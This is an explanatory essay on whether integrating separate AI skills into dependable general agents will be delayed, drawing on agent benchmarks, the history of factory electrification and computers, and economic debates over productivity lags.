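# Does integrating separate AI skills slow the arrival of general agents?

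## What integration means and where delay can arise

An AI agent is software that works toward a goal by taking actions and reacting to their results, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Most agents are now built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model can read a screenshot, write a plan or call another program, and researchers can test each of these skills separately. People disagree about how much they can infer from good scores on these tests about when a dependable general agent will arrive. Some expect agents to take decades to raise productivity, as electricity and computers did, while others think most of the work is already done.

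A component capability is one skill measured by itself, such as reading a screen, making a plan or calling a software tool. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, compared several published accounts of what makes up an agent and found that they converge on four skills: perception, planning, memory and tool use. Integration means making component capabilities work together dependably in one system. A general agent is an AI system that pursues varied goals over many steps, in settings it wasn't specially built for. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, gives a checkable version of that last condition: the agent's code, prompts and tools stay fixed from one environment to the next, and only the description of the environment changes. An agent can meet this condition even if it performs badly in every environment.

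A language model by itself only turns text and images into more text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of acting and observing. Many engineers now call this software the "harness", and some keep "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that this distinction does not hold in practice, since the running program keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents. The choice of term does not affect the question of delay, so "scaffold" can cover both. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) offers a more useful division of the software into six parts: what the model gets to observe, what stays in its working context, the control loop, the means of acting, the store of files and past state, and a layer that verifies and constrains the work.

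### The agent loop on an office task

Suppose a clerk has to reconcile a month of supplier invoices. The invoices arrive as email attachments, a spreadsheet records what the company ordered and paid, and approvals go through a web portal.

An agent with this job first observes, by opening the mailbox and reading an invoice from Harmon Supplies Ltd for $4,180. It then plans to find the matching order, compare the amounts, and approve the payment if they agree. It acts by using a tool to search the spreadsheet for the supplier's name. When it checks the result, it finds that the search returned nothing. That empty result is its next observation, so it changes the plan and searches by order number, which turns up "Harmon Supp.", with the sum split over two payments. The agent repeats the loop for the approval and for the next invoice. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study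 for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as what makes a system an agent, because it lets the system try another approach when the first one fails.

The untidy records are typical of the work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a team of AI agents built partly for this job. The difficulties it lists include supplier names that vary, payments split across periods, and gaps between invoice and payment dates. The system divided the job into eight steps, and other agents criticized the output. In the run described, the critics forced five automatic retries because of errors that a person would otherwise have had to trace by hand.

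### How the parts can pass and the whole fail

Suppose the model reads invoice fields correctly 99 times in 100, but on one invoice it misreads a 1 as a 7. In a reading test, that error loses one mark. In the loop, the wrong amount doesn't match the order, so the agent emails the supplier a complaint. The planning was sound given that number, and the email tool worked. A planning test would never have caught the error, because such tests supply the correct facts.

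A second kind of failure begins with a plan that was right when the agent made it. Halfway through the batch, the supplier sends a corrected invoice. The agent can read the correction accurately and still carry on as before. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by running fifteen open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 24 invented tasks. One task was three-way matching, the standard check of an invoice against the purchase order and the record of goods received. Ten of the models completed it when they had the right information from the start. When the models first received an outdated detail and then an explicit correction, six of those ten failed, and none of the other five succeeded. Each model had a single try under each condition, so luck may account for some of this. Across all the tasks, 52 successes turned into failures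 under correction and 20 failures turned into successes, which gives a rough idea of how much luck was involved.

The third failure is a tool error that goes unnoticed. The agent clicks "approve" and the portal's reply leaves it unclear whether the approval went through. A careful clerk would check the record. Zhu and colleagues built this situation into twelve of their tasks. The first attempt to change a record drew an ambiguous reply, and the change had taken effect in one version of the task but not in the other. In 235 of the 310 runs where the reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the record nor successfully retried, and in 214 of those 235 it submitted its work anyway. Where the change had not taken effect, none of the runs without a check or retry reached the goal. The two strongest models had each completed eleven of the twelve tasks when replies were clear, but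 they succeeded in only about half their runs when replies were ambiguous.

These were small models, well behind the commercial frontier, and the benchmark replaced images with written transcriptions, so it did not test for misread fields. *Finch* (2025) tested stronger systems on messier material, using 172 finance and accounting workflows drawn largely from the archives of the energy company Enron. GPT 5.1 Pro, then one of the best models available, completed 44.3% of the workflows that contained one or two tasks and 23.5% of those with more. *Finch* attributes the difficulty to the combination of messy files, long chains of steps, specialist knowledge and mixed formats. These results are a year old, and models have since improved. Workflows with more tasks may also contain harder ones, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole gap.

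These failures fit the distinction Reid and colleagues draw between capability, which is success under given conditions, and reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. Small error rates compound over a long job, but that is only part of the problem. Several of the failures above happen between skills, where a person or system has to decide that a result looks odd and should be checked again.

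The missing piece was rather small in one of Rodionov's experiments. Rodionov tested a general agent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and compared it with an agent organized specially for those games. The special agent had no extra knowledge of the rules, yet it scored higher. Rodionov then had a simple script, instead of the model, decide when to restart a game. The script followed a convention that the general agent had already received in writing. That change alone closed roughly 34 to 60% of the gap, though some of the gain may come from the agent doing more computation. Even so, both sides of the argument about delay can cite the result, one because the agent had the information and failed to use it well, and the other because a minor repair recovered a good part of the loss.

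### Three dates and two lags

Arguments about delay often fail to distinguish three dates. The first is when each skill, tested separately, meets the standard that the job requires. The second is when a single agent exists that does the whole job dependably. The third is when the effect shows up in firms and in the economy. The integration lag is the time between the first and second dates, and the adoption lag is the time between the second and third.

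Suppose the component skills for invoice work are good enough in year 0, a dependable agent exists in year 3, and accounting departments become measurably more productive in year 11. The integration lag is three years and the adoption lag is eight. An economist looking at productivity figures would find no gain in year 2, because there is no agent yet, and none in year 8, because firms are still rewriting their approval rules around an agent that has existed for five years. The economist could not tell from these figures alone whether integration or adoption was causing the delay.

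The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, makes a similar distinction, listing "system integration" and "deployment" as separate stages of development. During integration, developers combine models with other components into a product that is ready for use. During deployment, they put the product to use. These stages match the two lags only loosely, because a company can have a product ready for sale well before anyone would let it handle the payments unsupervised.

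The first of the three dates is the hardest to pin down, partly because the accuracy a skill needs depends on its use. Reading 99 fields in 100 correctly may be enough for an assistant whose work a clerk reviews, but too low for unattended payments. Model-native training, which trains planning and tool use into the model itself instead of supplying them through outside software, also makes the date harder to identify. Reid and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in agents to targeted training by the model developers, including practice on tasks whose results a computer can check. Where that happens, the parts and their combination improve together, so there may never be a day when the parts are finished but the combined system doesn't yet exist.

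People often use evidence about one lag as evidence about the other. For example, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI's slow spread through firms shows that it lacks ability. He reasons that if models matched human workers, companies would take them on more easily than they hire people, and AI developers would be earning trillions of dollars a year. This argument uses slow adoption to show that the second date has not arrived. It works only if the adoption lag for a human-level system would be very short, which is the point in dispute.

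Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputed it in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that models are improving fast and that their spread through the economy, which follows from their ability, is also fast. Legal review, security checks and staff training slow adoption at a large firm, even when a single developer can start using the same tool at once. In support, Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year and reached nine to ten billion dollars in 2025. That growth is good evidence that customers quickly adopt what already works, but it doesn't show how near a general agent is.

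People also make the opposite mistake of reading a measurement of ability as an economic forecast. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The research organization METR, which publishes the best-known series, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The tasks come mostly from software work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the business. A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Faisal's news report *AI Can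 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models had reached tasks of about one working week.

Arguments about when general agents will arrive often use two other terms, overhang and warning time. An overhang is ability that models or components already have and that a small further step could release. Warning time is the time between a recognizable sign that general agents are near and their arrival.

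### Two meanings of "general"

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because many sectors use it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. The term goes back to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995. "General" there refers to breadth of use, while in "general intelligence" it refers to breadth of ability, which comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-level scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, which runs from an agent that has mastered one game to a system that can do every kind of human cognitive work.

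The 2026 essay *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* argues that people confuse general ability with general use because both are called "general", and it cites the European Union's AI Act as a text that keeps to the economist's meaning, wide use. That reading is doubtful, because the Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can competently perform, which sounds much more like ability than use.

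A general agent and a general-purpose technology can each exist without the other. A general agent that existed in one laboratory and had no customers would not yet be a general-purpose technology. Language models could spread through every office in the world as tools that people supervise step by step, without anyone having built a general agent. A precedent from electricity therefore bears most directly on the adoption lag. Applying it to the integration lag requires a further argument that the inside of an agent, like an economy, needs many separate inventions before the parts yield benefits.

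One view accepts that argument and holds that general agents will arrive long after their components, because they first need complements, which are the inventions, skills and organizational changes that raise the value of another technology. A second view holds that integration is a short step, which a better scaffold or further training can complete soon after the components are good enough. A third view holds that general ability will come as a system of many specialized services, and that no single agent need ever have it.

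## How electricity and computers waited for further inventions

Electric motors and computers both worked well for decades before national productivity figures showed much benefit from them. Economists have explained the wait partly with a theory of why inventors in different industries delay one another, and partly with a detailed history of what manufacturers had to change before they benefited from motors.

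### Why separate inventors invest too little and too late

The theory comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies*. It gives these technologies three features, which are wide use, continuing improvement and "innovational complementarity". The third means that a technology prompts further inventions by raising the returns to research in the sectors that use it. The electric motor had this feature because it let designers put power anywhere in a building, and so plan factories that a central steam engine could not have served. Cheaper energy was only a small part of its benefit.

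In their model, one sector makes the core technology, and many application sectors buy it and invent things around it. Improving the core technology raises what each application sector earns from its own research. Better applications raise demand for the core technology, so its maker earns more by improving it. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, describe this as a coordination game that can produce a virtuous or a vicious circle.

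An invented example shows how the game can go wrong. A motor maker can develop a better motor for $12 million. Three industries buy motors, and each can redesign its machines for $6 million. For each industry, using the better motor in old machines is worth $2 million, redesigning machines but keeping the old motor is worth $3 million, and doing both is worth $12 million. If everyone invests, the gains come to $36 million and the costs to $30 million. But everyone waits, because investing alone loses money. An industry that redesigns alone spends $6 million to gain $3 million. A maker that improves the motor alone spends $12 million to create $6 million of value, and can collect only part of that in higher prices.

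Trust would solve this version of the problem, but not every version. Suppose the maker can charge each industry half of what the better motor adds. With redesigned machines the motor adds $9 million, so each industry pays $4.5 million and clears $1.5 million after paying for its redesign. The maker collects $13.5 million and also clears $1.5 million. If a redesign cost $7 million instead, the project would still be worth doing, because it would produce $36 million in value for $33 million in costs. But an industry would clear only $0.5 million by redesigning, and $1 million by putting the better motor into its old machines. If one industry did that, the maker could no longer recover its costs and the project would fail. The industry has no reason to count the benefit that its redesign would bring to the maker and, through a better motor, to the other two industries.

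Bresnahan and Trajtenberg summed up the outcome as "too little, too late". The delay arises because each industry has to guess how good the motor will be in several years, and the maker has to guess what its customers will invent. Bad guesses slow down both the industries and the maker.

This assumes separate firms dealing at arm's length. A single owner of the motor maker and the three industries would count the full $36 million and go ahead. A large customer can have some of the same effect, as the American military did with early computer chips. One developer can both train a model and write its scaffold, so how far the theory applies to agents depends on who makes the parts.

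### Electric motors in the factory

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard precedent in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) is the fullest source on the engineering, and draws on the journals and meeting records of engineers of the time.

Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. It turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts and shorter shafts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work could stop throughout the building. Building factories with several floors kept the machines close to the engine. Belts ran up through holes in the ceilings, and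 fire could spread through the same holes.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first drove machinery with it a year later. The early motors produced less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague introduced larger, reliable ones in 1885. Factory owners mostly used them to replace the steam engine and changed nothing else. In 1895, a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts.

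This substitution could not save much money. Devine puts energy at 0.5 to 3% of the total cost of making a product. Even a manufacturer who cut the fuel bill by a quarter would therefore have lowered total costs by less than 1%.

In the 1890s, engineers began to divide the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total. This arrangement, called group drive, let a manager run one department at night without turning the shafts in the others. It also let architects put workshops in separate wings. A breakdown stopped only one group.

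The next step was to give each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. In the 1890s, most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines, because it could require five or seven times as much total motor capacity. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small, but a separate motor has to meet its own machine's peak demand.

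The benefits came from removing the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could travel where belts had been. Lighting improved, and oil no longer dripped from the ceiling. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said in 1901 that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times the power. At the same meeting, the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Factories could also have a single storey and lighter walls, which no longer had to hold up shafting. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that materials moved through such buildings faster and more reliably.

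National figures changed much later. The table combines Devine's figures for electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery with two productivity indexes he took from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of machine drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
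| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from being rare in factories to being their main source of power, but output per hour rose by only about 13% a decade. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, then rose by half. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year in the three decades before 1919 and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few fast-growing industries cannot explain the change.

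In his 1990 paper, David counted from around 1880, when Edison's lamp and the first central stations appeared. Twenty years later, about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. Motors took another twenty years to reach half. David also compared industries and estimated that the growth of motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the productivity acceleration of the 1920s.

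David and Wright argue that manufacturers waited so long mainly because their old factories still worked. An owner would lose money by scrapping a serviceable steam plant, so owners often installed electric motors beside the old equipment. Power was also expensive until utilities built large stations and linked their networks, and real prices fell substantially only from about 1914. Factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves in 1909, but by 1919 they were buying it for 57%. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms could put up new buildings designed around cheap purchased power.

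### Computers and the missing productivity

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives American total factor productivity growth as about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 and 0.04% from 1966 to 1989. Growth in output per hour outside farming slowed further before it recovered, averaging 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points below its pace in the 1950s and 1960s.

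David sorts the explanations into three groups. Statisticians may have been measuring output badly. If a new computer does twice the work of last year's at the same price, the improvement won't appear in the figures unless someone adjusts for it. Enthusiasts may have oversold computers. Or the benefits may have been real but slow, because firms first had to find out what to do with the machines. David had argued for this last explanation since 1989, and he called the process a "regime transition". He wrote that the technology required changes in buildings and equipment, workers' skills, forms of organization, law, regulation and habits of mind, and that such changes usually take decades.

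David reports a 1997 calculation by Daniel Sichel of how much computers added to economic growth. Computer hardware earned income equal to about 0.9% of national output and software about 0.7%, and their quantities were growing at roughly 17% and 15% a year. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives a combined contribution of about 0.26 percentage points a year. This suggests that firms had too few computers for anyone to expect them to transform the national figures by 1990. David accepted this but thought it left the collapse in productivity growth unexplained.

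Growth in output per hour then rose. In a slightly broader series that includes farms, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 1.5% a year for 1990–95 and one percentage point higher for 1995–98. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration between the two halves of the decade to using information technology and making computers. The timing fit David's account, though he had been careful not to read too much into a few good years.

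The caution was sensible, because productivity growth slowed again in the 2000s. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2014) found little sign that productivity grew faster after the late 1990s in the American manufacturing industries that used computers most. Where output per worker did rise faster, output fell and employment fell faster. This result does not fit well with the idea that firms slowly learn to use computers and then grow.

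The length of the computer lag is also hard to measure because it depends on the starting date. The upturn came more than forty years after the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, about 25 years after the microprocessor of 1971, and about 14 years after the IBM personal computer of 1981. David's comparison with electricity works best with one of the earlier dates, but the cheap desktop computers that became common arrived late.

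### How investment can look like a loss of productivity

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why measured productivity might fall when firms adopt a valuable technology. Firms that buy a new machine also spend heavily on training, new procedures and redesigned products. Statisticians count the machine as investment but miss much of the rest, because no one sells it on a market. The firms therefore appear to be using more labor to produce less.

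A hypothetical company has 100 workers, who produce output worth 100 a year. For two years, it moves ten of them to reorganizing the work around new software. Assuming for simplicity that the new system brings in nothing until it is finished, sales fall to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten workers are producing a better way of running the company, worth 10 a year, so true output is still 100.

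In year three all the workers return to ordinary production, and output rises to 106. A statistician sees the same 100 workers and reports that productivity has jumped by nearly 18%, from 90 to 106. Much of the jump comes from the ten workers returning to production. Part of the rest is a return on the 20 the company invested over two years. Suppose a normal return on that investment, including wear and tear, is 5 a year. The company then produces 106 from inputs worth 105, a true improvement of about 1%. The measured series runs 100, 90, 90, 106, and the corrected series runs 100, 100, 100, 101. On a chart, the measured series dips and then climbs past its starting point, which gives the J-curve its name.

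Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to estimate the missing investment. If investors value a firm's computers at far more than they cost, the excess may reflect the training and procedures that came with them. With that correction, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level, mostly because of software. The method depends heavily on why investors value a firm highly. They will also pay more for a firm that has gained a monopoly, which is not a hidden investment in productivity.

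Evidence from individual firms is more direct. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers returned about as much as an ordinary investment, but over five to seven years their contribution was up to five times as large. One would expect this pattern if companies spend several years changing their work around the machines.

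The software in the numerical example could have worked perfectly from the first day, so a dip in productivity after firms adopt AI agents would not show that the agents don't work.

### Fitting the motor and redesigning the factory

Several kinds of delay separated Edison's first power station from the boom of the 1920s, and only one of them, technical assembly, closely resembles building an agent. An engineer who fits a motor to a lathe is doing technical assembly, which means making working parts work together. A manager who moves the lathe, retrains its operator and reroutes the materials is reorganizing a business around something that already works.

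| Delay | When it eased | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools built for belts and pulleys | Several large lathe makers had adapted 30% of their lines by 1904, but built-in motors were still only a "trend" in 1928 | Technical assembly |
| Alternating-current motors that could not vary their speed well | After 1900, as more machines did one specialized job | Technical assembly |
| Layout, handling of materials and division into workshops | From the 1890s in some new plants, widely in the 1920s | Reorganization |
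| Old steam plants too useful to scrap | Mainly the 1920s | Reorganization |
| Expensive electricity | From about 1914 | Neither: supply of power |
| Procedures and skills around computers | Five to seven years or more within a firm | Reorganization |

Good parts can take longer to combine than one might expect, as happened with electric motors and machine tools. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that motors would make no lasting progress in machine tools until someone designed the tool and the motor for each other. Devine concludes that such machines were probably not in wide use until after the First World War.

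The first working examples came much sooner, however. A few manufacturers had done away with shafting before 1900, and Crocker reported large gains in output by 1901. If Sprague's motors of 1885 count as good enough components, this suggests an integration lag of roughly 10 to 15 years for the best factories, followed by an adoption lag of about 20 years before the national figures moved. The split is rough, because the motors were still improving and the date when they were ready is open to argument. Crocker's examples also came from people who were pleased with their motors, some of whom sold electrical equipment.

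The two kinds of delay also reinforced each other. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes while most customers still owned belts, and customers had less reason to remove the belts while lathes were still built for them. This is a small-scale example of the problem Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe. The Detroit Edison Company began to get around it in 1905 by lending motors to manufacturers and supplying engineers to install them without charge.

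With computers, reorganization seems to have accounted for far more of the delay. Most of the items on David's list, from skills to regulation, are changes in people and institutions. The firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied earned an ordinary return on their computers almost immediately, so the machines must already have been doing useful work.

### Disputes over the dates and the size of the gains

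Devine describes group drive as a major system in factories through the First World War, but some popular accounts of electrification leave it out. History News Network, for example, tells how owners replaced the steam engine with a dynamo, gained almost nothing, and eventually discovered the single-floor factory with a small motor for each worker. Group drive saved perhaps 20 to 25% of the coal, made production more flexible, and reduced the damage from breakdowns. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended it for many jobs. Keeping it may have been a sensible choice at the prices manufacturers faced, and not necessarily a failure of foresight.

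David and Wright also doubt that electricity alone caused the productivity surge of the 1920s. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years before. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that these changes in the labor market and electrification reinforced each other. If they are right, the timing of the surge depended partly on events unrelated to motors, so we can't infer from it how long a new technology takes to raise productivity.

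The evidence is thinner than the familiar charts suggest. Most of it compares whole industries, because the factory-level returns from the manufacturing census have not survived. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses reports that North Carolina's labor department published between 1905 and 1926, which describe individual factories. Unlike industry averages, such records can distinguish factories that improved because they bought motors from those that bought motors because they were already doing well.

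Other historians date the gains differently. Alexander Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argued that productivity across the American economy advanced fastest between 1929 and 1941, despite the Depression. On that view, the 1920s surge was largely confined to manufacturing, and the wider gains from the period's technologies came later. Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam had its largest effect on British productivity about a century after James Watt's engine, once high-pressure engines had spread, and that this effect was modest beside that of computers and communications. The lag was therefore about a century for steam, forty years for electricity and perhaps less for computers, but three cases are too few to establish that it is shrinking.

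Economists also disagree about whether computers repeated the electrical pattern. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the two eras, found a growth slowdown in each, judged the eras fundamentally similar and expected faster growth in the first half of this century. Robert Gordon had argued in 2000 that information technology fell short of electricity and would not bring comparable gains. The return of slow growth in the 2000s supports Gordon's view so far, although about half of the period in Jovanovic and Rousseau's forecast remains.

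A new technology may bring several cycles of slow and then faster growth, rather than one long wait followed by one boom. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt one after another. Each new adopter sets off its own cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end. The order of adoption also matters. Someone looking at the national average partway through could easily mistake one sector's early slump for the failure of the whole technology.

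Selection is also a problem. Lists of general-purpose technologies have grown to two dozen, and researchers have proposed adding carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. David and Wright worry that the concept is being applied too widely, since history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions. If economists apply the label mainly to technologies that eventually succeeded, then "it will take decades, but it will come" is close to true by definition, and it is of little use for predicting what will happen with a technology whose outcome is still unknown.

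### AI as a large technical system

Vannuccini and Prytkova go further and argue that AI does not fit the concept at all. They would class it as a large technical system, an idea the historian Thomas Hughes developed from his work on electric power networks. Such a system combines equipment, firms and rules that have to advance together. In AI, the technical parts are algorithms, computing power, data and the setting in which the software acts.

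Vannuccini and Prytkova begin with breadth of use, and distinguish a technology with many uses from one that is widely used. AI had many uses when they wrote, but in a survey of American firms covering 2017, only 2.8% were using or testing machine learning. In 2019, AI jobs made up no more than 2.4% of job advertisements in any sector. They also thought AI had close substitutes, since a firm could usually go back to older software or to people.

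These are the weakest parts of their case. The figures predate ChatGPT, and electricity and computers would have failed the same test at the same age. Electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1899, yet economists now generally regard electricity as a general-purpose technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova also described a field in which each program was tied to one task, but language models can now do many.

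Their account of where improvement comes from holds up better. In the standard model, one core technology improves and many industries respond. In AI, they argue, the pressure to improve runs in many directions at once. Makers of driverless cars want accurate algorithms and low-power chips. Drug companies want algorithms whose results can be explained, and medical data that privacy rules may keep out of reach. Progress in one part can stall until another catches up, so it tends to come in bursts.

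Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that customers caused most of the delay with electricity and computers because they had to reorganize. With AI, they expect producers to cause more of the delay, because producers must gather data, obtain hardware, hire specialists and get a first product working. More of the delay would then be technical and come before firms have anything to adopt. Their example is a company that must collect a new dataset before it can launch a product. They note that the company can shorten the wait by starting from a model that someone else has trained. Developers now do this routinely.

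The choice between the concepts of a large technical system and a general-purpose technology is less stark than it has been presented. Hughes built his account of large technical systems on electricity, which is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Electrification required power stations, transmission lines, motors and tariffs to develop together on the supply side and factories to change on the demand side, and factory owners in 1910 were still waiting for both.

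## The view that agents must wait for complements

Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after their owners had new buildings, new machine tools and cheaper power, and some researchers expect a similar wait with AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known form in 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a sequel, *AGI is not a milestone*, they applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they aren't predicting that AI will matter little.

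### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on research into how innovations spread. They separate progress in AI methods from product development, early adoption and the slower adaptation that follows. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate these stages with programming. Language models are the method, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with AI. Adaptation would mean extremely personalized software.

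A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. *AGI is not a milestone* says the other stages are held up by the need to develop useful products, train staff, reorganize companies, and settle laws and norms. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. Workers will also move to tasks that AI hasn't yet automated, so by the time a system outperforms people at most of today's jobs, those jobs may have changed.

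They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. In 1945 nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and it changed world politics at once. They think the arrival of AGI would be open to doubt and would not have such immediate effects, because large effects do not begin at any particular level of ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor use o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to search the web and use tools while reasoning, as their test case. They imagine a much better version that always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs. Asked to play chess, it would fetch a chess program and beat everyone. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI, but they still expect it to fail badly at many real tasks. They argue that an AI system can have general abilities but still has to be made useful largely one field at a time. As of 2025, no company had released a useful agent for booking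 travel, which is a trivial job for a person. They are therefore "extremely skeptical" that firms will get agents that can replace a human worker without careful evaluation and changes to the workflow.

### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, is a property of the AI system. Power, the ability to change the environment, depends on what people allow the system to do. They say Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two, since it includes both proving unsolved theorems (capability) and ordering materials or directing experiments (power). To outperform a medical researcher, an AI might have to run large experiments on people, and if society refuses to allow that, the AI can't do the job however capable it becomes.

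The distinction explains how a very capable agent could exist and change little, but it gives no reason to expect the agent itself to arrive late. The company with the invoices could let its agent approve payments today or withhold permission for ten years, and the software would be the same either way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, to stop firms from giving agents power without oversight. That is a forecast about how firms behave under competition, and people who accept the rest of the argument can reasonably doubt it.

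Narayanan and Kapoor make one large concession, that AI systems might speed up AI research without limit. This could have some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it, but even then they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they grant that their position can look "almost tautological" and explain that they state it because others hold the opposite one. Hardly anyone denies that a technology has to spread before it has large effects, but people disagree about how many years that takes. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate on precedents such as electricity, which have problems of dating and selection.

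### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI (programs like ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) with three older inventions to see which it most resembles. One is the light bulb, which made workplaces safer and easier to see in, and productivity grew faster while light bulbs spread. Suppose better lighting makes every workplace 2% more productive and takes ten years to reach them all. It would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth for a decade and nothing afterwards, although output would stay 2% higher.

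The dynamo's effect on growth lasted longer because it kept prompting new inventions, each with an effect like the light bulb's. The compound microscope made research cheaper, so it could raise growth for as long as people kept using it. Baily and colleagues call this third kind an invention of a method of invention.

"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" checks whether generative AI resembles the dynamo by looking for the three features of a general-purpose technology, starting with wide use. To see whether it resembles the microscope, the paper examines patents, company earnings calls and the topics that users ask about. It finds substantial evidence for both comparisons. The evidence on adoption was the most mixed. Job descriptions suggested that AI could help with a broad range of tasks, but surveys found that its use was concentrated in large corporations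 and that a large majority of firms saw no application for it in their business.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee faster growth, because older information technology contributed to the current trend and its effect is fading. In an invented example, productivity grows by 1.5% a year, and half a point of that comes from earlier computing. As that half point disappears, AI has to add the same amount just to keep growth at 1.5%. The test also doesn't show when the gains would arrive.

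### The cost of checking

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) expects AI to raise productivity growth less than computers did. He argues that computers mostly replaced slow ways of finding, storing and sending information. A spreadsheet could spread a bad input, but it did the arithmetic correctly. AI produces the writing or code itself, and its mistakes can look right, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check it. Frey calls this the "verification tax", and the net gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent checking.

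Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a court filing and an AI drafts one in minutes. If checking the citations takes three hours, the firm saves nearly seven. If the lawyer has to reconstruct the whole argument before signing, checking could take nine hours, and the firm would save less than one. Skipping the check risks filing errors. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a bankruptcy filing full of fabricated citations after opposing counsel found them.

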